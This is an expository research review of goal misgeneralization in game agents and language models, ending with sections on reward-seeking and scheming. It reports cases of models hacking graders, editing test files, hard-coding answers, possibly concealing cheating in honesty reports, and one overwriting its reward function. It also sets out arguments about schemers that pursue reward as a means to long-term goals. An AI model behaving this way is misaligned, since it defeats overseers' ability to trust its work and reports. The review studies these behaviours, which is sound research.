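Some behaviours were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained ten agents would have only about a 2% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 512 runs. Agreement across ten seeds, like that in the 2022 paper, is therefore good evidence about the usual outcome but weak evidence about rare ones. The effect of colour channels may be particular to toy games, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge, because real images rarely contain such pure colours. The variation between training runs is harder to dismiss. Because of it, someone who fully understood the environment and the training method might still not know which proxy a particular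 agent had learned.

### Keys and chests

Matthew Barnett named the proxy in the keys and chests game and predicted the failure before anyone had trained an agent on it. Koch and colleagues credit the design to his forum post *A Simple Environment for Showing Mesa Misalignment* (2019). In the game, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

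Barnett proposed training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys. Keys would then limit how many chests it could open, and it would come across plenty of chests while moving between keys. He hoped that it would learn to collect as many keys as possible. He predicted that in a maze with many keys and few chests, it would spend all its time collecting keys and get no reward. He suggested a strong test in a maze much larger than those in training, where a misaligned agent would collect many keys but open few or no chests. He also wanted to compare the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one optimal at collecting keys and the other at opening chests.

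Koch and colleagues built the game by adapting Heist, another Procgen game. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and their test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. This wasted time and would have lowered its reward if later rewards counted for less. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

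Barnett identified the right feature but overestimated how completely the agent would pursue it. The agent did open chests, except when the inventory distracted it. The team's description of its objective, "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests", is also looser than his. An agent whose objective was to *hold* as many keys as possible would avoid chests, because opening each one would use up a key. One reader of the 2021 forum post suggested that the objective might instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests.

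There is also less evidence for this game than for the others. The team reports no rate for the key-collecting behaviour and no comparison with hand-written programs. They show that average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but mazes with relatively few chests may also have had less reward available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who later used the game to test training on adversarially chosen levels, found it difficult to define a proxy goal for the game and settled on the average number of keys the agent was carrying. Their distinguishing levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting them.

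### Why the experimenters could list the proxies

A program generated every level, so anyone who reads its code can tell which features vary and which stay fixed. The ordinary maze game varies the layout, the size (from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares), the background and the position of the goal. Once the team fixed the cheese in the corner, its location became a candidate proxy alongside its appearance. In CoinRun, the candidates found this way would be the coin's position, the wall beside it, the direction of travel and the coin's appearance.

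The researchers could also change one feature at a time. They could move the coin without changing the enemies or obstacles, and make the wall permeable without moving the coin. Each change was a counterfactual test of a particular candidate proxy and required little more than another batch of levels. The researchers also knew which event earned the reward, so they could tell whether the agent had learned the wrong goal or the reward itself was wrong. Designers who train a system on human judgements of complex work have these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all.

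Even so, the lists were incomplete. The maze designers thought of colour and shape, but many agents seem to have responded to individual colour channels, and nobody had planned for a line that disappeared when the image shrank. The level program describes objects in terms people understand, while the agent receives 64 by 64 pixels with three numbers for each, so a feature that is simple in one description can be hard to notice in the other.

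The failure rates in these experiments are not estimates of how often misgeneralization happens elsewhere, because the researchers chose the correlations to produce it. They built correlations into the mazes and the keys and chests game, and they picked CoinRun, which already had one. In every game except keys and chests, the proxy also matched the reward perfectly in training. The results show that agents can keep their skills while following a proxy, and that a small change to the training levels can sometimes prevent them from following it.

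### Following a feature without representing it as a goal

Koch and colleagues attribute an objective to an agent when this helps to predict its behaviour, without assuming that the network represents the objective. They state in their 2022 version that the experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. This caution is reasonable, since the simple program that Armstrong and colleagues used as a baseline has no goal and still got nearly as many coins as the trained agent.

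The team tried its formal test for telling goals from fixed rules on paths in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 to the "agent" explanation for paths that led to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they rejoined a memorised route. The researchers had generated these paths by rule to imitate the different kinds of failure, so the result confirms that the calculation can tell such paths apart but provides no direct evidence about the networks that played CoinRun or the mazes.

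Mini and colleagues looked for goals inside the maze network, which has about 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through the network are 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of them appeared to track the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They also raised just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels, at the point that corresponded to a chosen location. The mouse often went to that location and ignored the real cheese, though this did not work for every location. Moving the cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

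This is much stronger evidence of a represented goal than a path through a maze can provide, but it concerns the cheese, which is the goal the designers intended. Mini and colleagues identified circuits for only that goal. The network might have a separate representation of the corner, which is the proxy, or it might simply have a habit of moving up and to the right when the cheese has too little influence on it.

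## What decides which correlated feature is learned

Any feature that accompanies reward in training could in principle become a proxy objective, but some are much more likely to than others. This depends on how well the feature predicts reward, how easily the learner can detect it and how much work it saves the learner. It also depends on how far the learner has progressed on the task and what it already associates with the feature. Most measurements come from classifiers and language models, and nearly all show only that the system uses a feature as a cue, not that it pursues the feature as an objective.

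### How reliably the feature predicts reward

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, studied a feature that predicted the right answer perfectly. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. "(Reward: 5)" appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside each wrong one. The model had to produce the correct letter, so it could either work out the answer or copy the letter of the option marked "(Reward: 5)".

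Jia and Wu then ran a counterfactual test, moving "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option without changing the question or options. The models chose the marked wrong option on 97 to 100% of the questions. Models fine-tuned on the same questions without annotations chose it on only 12 to 16%. When the researchers removed the annotations, accuracy averaged 72 to 78%, depending on the model family. A standard test without annotations would therefore have given little sign of the problem.

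The effect depended on how often the annotation marked the correct option in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one model followed misplaced annotations 5.3% of the time if annotations had been correct in half of the training examples, and 94.6% of the time if they had always been correct. Accuracy without annotations fell only from 91% to 86%. In a finer sweep of reliability levels on multiple-choice school maths problems, the rate of following rose steeply at high reliability. The midpoint of the rise was at 86% to 94% reliability, depending on the model.

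A model that always copies the marked option is correct as often as the annotation is, which may help explain where the rise occurs. In the maths experiment, models trained with a 50% reliable annotation got 81 to 87% of answers right when there was no annotation to follow. Copying would be more accurate once the annotation was right more often than that, which is close to where the measured rise occurs. The match is only suggestive, because a model can combine copying with solving the problem, and its skill changes during training.

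A model can learn a reliable feature even when it is rare. In one of Jia and Wu's training mixtures, about 61 of 6,000 questions had annotations. When they tested two models with the annotation on a wrong option, accuracy was 48% and 50%, compared with 82% and 67% for versions trained without annotations. With annotations on a tenth of the training questions, accuracy fell to 8% and 10%. The exact differences are uncertain because these were single training runs and the versions without annotations were tested on a larger set of questions.

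Jia and Wu caution that a model's outputs can depend on a cue without the model having internalized a goal. Their models only had to name a letter, so the tests could not show that the models pursued a goal. Jia and Wu also asked the models open-ended questions designed to reveal broader misalignment, and their scoring method flagged none of the answers from the models trained with annotations.

### How easily the learner can extract it

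A model can learn a simpler feature instead of a more reliable one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity in artificial data by the fewest straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate two classes as well as the feature allows. If one class has positive values of a feature and the other has negative values, one piece, a cut at zero, is enough. If the classes alternate in seven bands along a line, the boundary needs six pieces.

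The researchers trained small networks on data with one simple feature, which allowed 95% accuracy, and many complex seven-band features, each of which allowed 100%. The networks got about 95% of test examples right, but when the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The networks had relied on the simple feature even though each complex one was more predictive. They could have learned the complex features, since networks of the same kind reached 100% when the simple feature was missing from training.

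They found the same preference with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, and a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, even though one of them classified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes how simple features that are very informative about the answer grow disproportionately during training. If those features are enough to classify every training example, the network may effectively forget the rest. It is harder to say how far this extends to ordinary data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition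 of a feature. For example, it is easy to count the cuts needed to separate seven bands, but hard to do the same for polite and rude emails.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily the network can extract it. Their data contained a "core" feature and a less predictive "shortcut" feature, each of which they could amplify by multiplying it by a constant. Amplification adds no information about the label, so a statistically optimal classifier would ignore it. The researchers measured how far a network departed from that ideal:

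shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − optimal classifier's reliance on it

Reliance is how closely the decisions follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. The bias can range from −1 to 1, and one network in the paper had a bias of 0.53. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

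For a simplified, very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type that turns negative inputs into zero), Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for which feature has more influence. Let a be a feature's amplification and ρ its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ, where ρ = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2))

The second equation uses the standard error function erf to convert predictivity into a distance μ between the average feature value and zero. A predictivity of 0.90 gives μ ≈ 1.28, and 0.85 gives μ ≈ 1.04. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore needs about 1.24 times the amplification of a core feature that is right 90% of the time to have more influence. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times as much. The derivation relies on several approximations, and it predicts which feature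 has more influence but not how much more. Amplification makes no difference in a network without nonlinear units.

In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds against backgrounds that usually, but not always, matched the type of bird. The network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Availability also depends on how the learner receives its input, as in the maze experiments, where it received colour in separate channels.

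However, predictivity and availability are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut during learning and found that it was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. When there are several shortcuts, the measure can't detect one that the network learns later than the others, so an experimenter who used it to rank candidate proxies might miss one.

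Language models already have internal representations of many features before fine-tuning begins, so some features are easier to extract from the start. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, measured this in GPT-2, a small early language model that had to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. In training, a misleading feature, such as the word "review" before the rating, accompanied the target.

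Before reinforcement learning, Cruz and colleagues trained a classifier to detect each feature and measured how many bits it would take to transmit the feature's labels with the classifier's help. An easily extracted feature needs few bits. The researchers divided the bits for the misleading feature by the bits for the target, so a high ratio meant that the target was relatively easy to extract. When the two features always appeared together in training, tasks with higher ratios led to higher rewards on test prompts that contained only one of them. The ratio therefore helped predict, before fine-tuning, which feature the model would use.

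It also indicated how much contrary evidence the model would need, in the form of prompts containing only the misleading feature. With the most extractable targets, the model did well on these prompts even if it had never seen one in training. For three harder targets, they had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training set. In the 50% case, reward on prompts with both features fell sharply, possibly because the model had learned to act as though the target was never present. The researchers tested one pair of features at a time and left out runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, so the relationship may be less consistent in ordinary training.

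### How much computation pursuing it saves

An agent that pursues the training objective directly has to work out which actions will advance it. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can do some of this work beforehand, by giving the agent a goal that already contains useful proxies. They call this pre-computation. Because the agent doesn't have to infer why a proxy matters, it can use more of its computation to plan how to achieve the proxy, and it avoids the mistakes it might make in that inference.

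Suppose that in the keys and chests game, the nearest chest the agent can open is 40 moves away and a useful key is 5 moves away. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, sequences to check for the key and 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, for the chest. An agent that checks every sequence but can plan only five moves ahead could not tell which move was best if it valued only chests, but it could find its way to the key if it also valued keys.

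Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring directly about pain makes that calculation unnecessary.

The argument requires a fairly stable causal link between the proxy and the training objective. If keys led to chests in some training mazes but not in others, an agent that always pursued keys would lose reward in the others, and training would favour an agent that first checked whether keys led to chests. The link can be imperfect, because better planning may make up for occasional losses of reward. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure towards proxies to be stronger in complex environments,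 where there is more computation to save and more proxies to choose from. By the same reasoning, penalising a system for slow computation could make proxy objectives more likely.

Research on reward design gives some support to the claim that limited agents benefit from goals that differ from their designers' goals. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* describes earlier work by the same researchers on the hypothesis that a well-designed reward can reduce the performance lost to computational limits, such as a limit on how far ahead an agent plans. But reward design adjusts the agent's reward explicitly, so this work doesn't show that ordinary training puts such goals inside a network.

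The language-model results are only an indirect test of pre-computation. Jia and Wu's models relied on the annotation when its link to the answer was stable and mostly ignored it when the link was weak. Pre-computation predicts this, but so does any account in which training favours reliable predictors. The maths questions may be more informative. As the annotation became perfectly reliable, maths accuracy without it fell from 81–87% to 32–41%, while accuracy without it on CommonsenseQA stayed high. If the maths took more work, copying the annotation would have saved more of that work. However, the two experiments also used different annotation formats and training settings, so Jia and Wu offer no causal explanation for the difference. They leave simplicity bias as a hypothesis about cue-following in general, because they did not measure how complex the competing rules were.

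A better test would use problems that differ only in the number of steps to a solution, with an annotation that is equally reliable and visible in all of them. If pre-computation matters, models should start copying the annotation at a lower reliability when the problems take more steps.

### How well the learner does the task

Pre-computation might lead us to expect a learner to rely more on proxies where it struggles, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something close to the opposite in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. The reward depended only on the final answer.

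In each training run, the researchers attached an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind, such as a tag resembling a web-index label before each factual question. They then gave the agent maths problems with and without the tag. On a set of school maths problems, its search rate was 0.9% without the tag and 40.1% with it. On harder maths problems, the rate rose from 2.7% to 22.6%. An agent trained without the tag hardly responded to it.

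Yang and colleagues found no comparable increase in Python use on factual questions when they attached code-related cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the maths problems. They also swapped the cues, putting code-related cues on factual questions and search-related cues on maths problems. The table gives the largest increase in unnecessary tool use for each combination, across three cues and two test sets.

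| Meaning of the cue | Questions it accompanied in training | Largest increase in unnecessary tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Factual (accuracy improved) | 39.2 points, searches |
| Code | Factual (accuracy improved) | 3.5 points, searches |
| Code | Maths (accuracy stayed flat) | 5.2 points, Python calls |
| Search | Maths (accuracy stayed flat) | 2.2 points, Python calls |

The 5.2-point increase is probably not a learned effect, because the same cue raised Python use by 4.1 points on the same questions in an agent trained without the cue.

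Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the factual and maths questions to the agent's competence. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that an agent associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use the tool reliably, and warn that more capable agents could be more susceptible.

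Improvement during training, rather than prior ability, may have determined whether the agent learned to rely on the cue. Before training, the agent could correctly answer about 58% of the harder maths problems in the final tests, but only about 25% of the factual questions. During training, successful searches on factual questions became more likely while the cue was present, so the cue could become part of what prompted a search. The agent improved little on maths problems, so there was little improvement for a cue to become associated with. This would explain the results without implying that every skilled agent is more vulnerable. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train agents that start with different levels of skill.

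The cue also had to be reliable. When the cue was an instruction about answer format, searches on the harder maths problems rose by 21.7 points if all the training questions with the cue were factual. The increase was about 12 points when 90% or 80% of them were factual, and it disappeared at 70%. This threshold comes from one cue and only one 30-step training run per condition, so it could easily be different elsewhere.

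An unnecessary search often doesn't harm the final answer, so a reward for correct answers may do little to discourage it. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the cue raised searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems did not fall overall.

### What pretraining associates with the feature

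The swapped cues suggest that a feature's meaning can strongly affect whether an agent learns to rely on it. Code-related cues accompanied the factual questions as consistently as search-related cues did, and the agent learned to search in both cases, but the code-related cues had little effect on its searches. Presumably the model had learned in earlier training to associate notebook headers with code and index labels with searching, though the study didn't measure those associations directly.

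Jia and Wu's control experiment suggests the opposite. They replaced "Reward" in the annotations with the nonsense word "Florp" and trained new models. These models followed the misplaced annotation on 99.3 to 100% of the questions, so following it did not require a prior association with the word or any belief about what a grader rewards. Neutral words such as "Temperature" worked just as well.

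Differences in training could explain why meaning mattered so much more in one study than in the other. Jia and Wu showed each model 8,000 examples three times, always with the correct letter as the target. Yang and colleagues ran 30 steps of 64 questions each, which is less than two passes through their 1,000 examples. The annotation in the fine-tuning study also identified the answer, whereas the cues in the tool study only indicated which tool might help. Perhaps a cue with a matching meaning has an initial advantage that matters less with more training or a more direct signal. Nobody varied these conditions within one experiment, so this is a guess.

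Meaning did affect how strongly Jia and Wu's models used a cue they had already learned. Jia and Wu trained a model with the word "Reward", then replaced only that word in the test questions. The model followed "points" on 96% of the questions, "Florp" on 81%, "Temperature" on 55% and "Cost" on 23%. This ranking varied between models and question formats.

In a separate experiment, Jia and Wu trained models on ordinary requests, with instructions promising reward, points or "florps" for an appropriate response. They then promised the same thing for declining to answer harmless questions. Two of the three models always declined, whichever word was used. The third declined 100% of the time for reward, 94% for points and 79% for florps. Models trained without such promises never declined.

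Some of the tendency to follow the cue may exist before a model has seen the cue in fine-tuning. Jia and Wu fine-tuned one model on general instructions without annotations, and it still chose the wrong option marked "(Reward: 5)" on 59.7% of the questions. Models fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA without annotations did so much less often. Training on annotated questions may therefore preserve a tendency that training on unannotated questions would have suppressed. Jia and Wu acknowledge that they would need to test the original models the same way to settle this.

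### What can be measured before training

If the training set is fixed, designers can calculate the reliability of any feature they can name by counting how often it accompanies the correct answer. This is harder in reinforcement learning, because the agent's own actions affect what it encounters. If an agent begins to search more often, for example, the correlation between searching and reward may change. Designers can estimate this correlation from an early policy, but they have to keep measuring it during training.

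Designers can also measure beforehand how easily a feature can be extracted from a pretrained model, as Cruz and colleagues showed with GPT-2. For a network that starts from random weights, designers can compare obvious properties such as size on the screen, but the availability measured in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* comes from the learning process itself.

Prompting a model before training can reveal some of its existing associations, but a negative result offers little reassurance. Before training, Yang and colleagues' agent searched on at most 0.4% of the school maths problems with any of the search-related cues, including the one that later produced the 39.2-point increase. A designer testing the cues at that stage would have had no reason to suspect that one.

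Designers can check a model's initial skill before training, but not how quickly it will improve at each part of the task. They can track its improvement during training by scoring each kind of question separately and repeating the counterfactual tests on saved versions of the model. The computation that a proxy saves is the hardest factor to measure at any stage. It is easy to calculate for a planner that checks every sequence of moves, but none of these studies measured it inside a trained network.

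Even good measurements of these factors would leave some uncertainty about the result. In their maths experiment, Jia and Wu trained three models with the same 95% reliable annotation. Gemma followed it less often than Qwen3 and Llama did, and the order of those two changed with the random seed.

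## The grader and the score as candidate proxies

Every training environment contains a process that assigns the reward, while features such as coins, keys and background colours vary between environments. For language models, this process is often a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs, for instance by running tests on its code. The grader's score determines the reward, so the two go together in every environment. The score is also a proxy, since a program can pass the tests without doing what the designers wanted.

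When the grader is imperfect, its verdict predicts reward better than success at the task does. Suppose a model submits 100 programs, 60 of them correct, and the tests accept 57 of the correct programs and 8 of the incorrect ones. Whether a program is correct then predicts its reward in 89 cases, while whether it passes the tests predicts its reward in all 100.

Designers can weaken the red-door proxy by adding a red box that earns nothing, but they cannot add a case that separates reward from the grader's verdict, because the grader scores that case too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a policy that correctly anticipates its grader earns high reward, so training cannot penalise it. Training can correct a model's mistakes about what the grader rewards, but this only makes the model better at anticipating the grader.

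A system can pursue the verdict only if it has some notion of a grader, which the agents in the coin game presumably lacked. The earlier training data of language models includes text about graders and reinforcement learning, and coding tasks often contain obvious signs of grading, such as test files. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

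A system is reward-seeking if it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. A system can earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it needed no concept of a grader to do this. The models that copied the option marked "(Reward: 5)" didn't need one either, since other models copied a nonsense word just as readily.

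### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which predicts an AI system's motivations from what training selects. A follow-up by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes it as a causal graph. The graph starts with cognitive patterns, the parts of a system's computation that drive its actions. A pattern's actions produce results, such as a passed test, that lead to reward. Reward strengthens the pattern, which then has more influence on what the system does in deployment. On this model, the patterns most likely to drive later behaviour are those whose actions in training do most to cause their own selection.

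Three families of motivation could do this well, and each aims at a different part of the causal chain. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain such as reward, for its own sake. Schemers have a long-term goal that influence in deployment would help them achieve, so they seek reward as a means. The third family is a kludge, a collection of task-specific drives, such as drives to hard-code the expected test results or flatter the user. These drives aim at things that lead to reward rather than at reward itself.

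If all three families were perfectly adapted to training, they would all exploit the grader whenever that raised their score, so their behaviour in training would not distinguish them. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026) compares them on simplicity instead. Reward-seekers and schemers may have an advantage because, unlike kludges, each has a single goal that applies in every context, and training strengthens such a goal in more situations.

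Scheming also requires the system to reason that reward serves its long-term goal, and to watch for situations where it doesn't. If that extra reasoning never changes an action in training, it may weaken or never develop, leaving a fitness-seeker. This favours reward-seeking over scheming, though Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise and sees no special reason to expect reward-seekers in particular. A system that wanted to stay in use, even if that meant getting less reward, might be more likely to survive selection.

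The advantage of score-seeking over a kludge of task-specific drives is less clear. "Get a high score" is a short goal, but a model that pursues it still has to work out what will score well on each task. Task-specific drives make that inference unnecessary, a benefit Hubinger and colleagues call pre-computation. The advantage probably depends on how varied the training is. A few drives could be enough for a model trained on one kind of coding problem. Training on thousands of different tasks would require many more, and a general ability to guess what graders reward would be useful in all of them.

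The behavioural selection model also omits some possible causes of motivation. According to the follow-up, one of these is a system's own reflection, which might be the dominant cause. Motivations may also keep changing in deployment, much as culture changed human motives that natural selection had already shaped.

Even "reward" is ambiguous as a goal. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* distinguishes systems that want reward only in the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward) from systems that also want it in other episodes, for instance for every copy of the same model. A training method called confessions could distinguish them. A model does a task, then earns a separate reward for reporting honestly how it did it. A model that cheated on the task will admit it if it cares only about the current episode, but may hide the cheating if it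 also cares about later ones, because developers who learn of the trick could remove it.

The post tentatively estimates that 55% of reward-seekers in the near future would care only about the current episode, 25% would care about later episodes and behave well in training to protect that goal, and 20% would care about later episodes but not protect the goal. These figures assume that the system is a reward-seeker and don't measure how likely that is.

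### The dispute over whether reward becomes a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not come to care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. In his account, reward shapes the agent's computations and makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but those computations need not be about reward.

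Turner considers a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is responding to rubbish when it earns the reward, so training strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish, picking it up and throwing it away. Later, the robot works out that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because thoughts about the button have never contributed to an action that earned reward. If the robot cares about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

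Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward needn't make reward their main aim, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, like the redness of the doors in the maze. He adds that human evolution didn't make spreading genes people's main aim either. He isn't persuaded by mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the reward-maximising policy, because they assume that an agent explores far more than any real agent could.

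Turner's answer works best when reward and success at the task always coincide. They don't in the programming example, where the tests are flawed, so training favours passing the tests over writing correct code. But passing the tests and receiving the reward still coincide, so training doesn't favour wanting the reward over wanting the tests to pass. An imperfect grader therefore better explains why a model would learn to exploit tests than why it would come to want the reward itself.

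Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of this disagreement may be about whether the target belongs to the algorithm or to the network it trains, since an algorithm can adjust a network to increase reward even if the resulting network pursues something else.

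In 2022, Turner argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent sought it early in training, when it would not yet know about reward. He withdraws this argument in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, because a language model already understands what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

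People asked Turner whether reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in their graders, had already proved him wrong. He answers that nearly all known cases are specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended solution such as hard-coding the test answers. He contrasts these cases with an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged the language model Claude to edit its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that Claude had no strong drive to increase its reward, although a model might also leave its reward function alone because it expects developers to notice.

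Some readers of the post were not convinced that the distinction matters. One thought that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, really wants to "solve the task" in some coding contexts, but that its idea of solving the task includes tampering with tests and so is closer to reward than to human intentions. This reader doubted that o3 would overwrite its reward if it could. Another asked why this mattered, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that developers who expect a model to want literal reward should put more effort into protecting the reward function, and that models may keep receiving rewards in deployment.

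The boundary can also be hard to draw. One reader mentioned a model that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer to return zeros. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They set aside whether the model wants the score itself.

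A model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of this, because the model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its reasoning often doesn't match its final action. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt sometimes works. The researchers' blog summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a training version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number, alongside stray text showing that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But models can recognise such prompts as tests. In one example, GPT-5.5 did so and submitted the code that users would prefer.

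The researchers therefore teach the belief through fine-tuning. They begin with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a comprehension, which is a single expression, or with a for-loop that adds items one at a time. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions, and another in which a second authority, such as users, prefers loops. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents describe only what each authority wants, because if they also described AI systems writing comprehensions, the fine-tuned model might simply imitate those systems.

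One copy of the model trains on both sets of documents. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed, in which graders reward loops and users prefer comprehensions. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers record how often each uses comprehensions.

Let f be the use of comprehensions and ¬f the use of loops. G is the grader, D is the other authority, and R is the share of programs that show f after training on the stated preferences. The grader gap is

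R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, or 100 percentage points. One that always follows the other authority has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of about 0.

The experiments include a second authority because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught models only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might write what the grader rewards because it assumes that users want the same thing. Giving users the opposite preference in the documents rules out this explanation.

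When they average over several features, the researchers use log-odds instead of percentages:

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

This helps when a feature is already very common or very rare. For example, if a model already uses double quotes in 97% of programs, a new belief can raise that rate by at most 3 percentage points, however strongly the model responds to it.

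### Checking the measure on models with known training

To check that the gap reflects what a model is trying to satisfy, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the model had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader over users on average. The researchers think that this version had learned its preference least well, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. A small gap in the grader's favour therefore does not rule out that a model has learned to please users.

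A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems, both of which had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured their gaps for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). Compared with the unmodified models, the gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi did.

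The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them cannot explain why the models changed their coding style. Learning to exploit one kind of grader seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

### Changes over the o3 training run

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies, covering six pairs of authorities, three coding-style features and both directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

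Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, though a general increase in how strongly the model responded to authorities would probably have affected them too. The researchers also considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the trend. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks but smaller on a set of harder programming exercises and a set that included ethical dilemmas, where it was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs of authorities.

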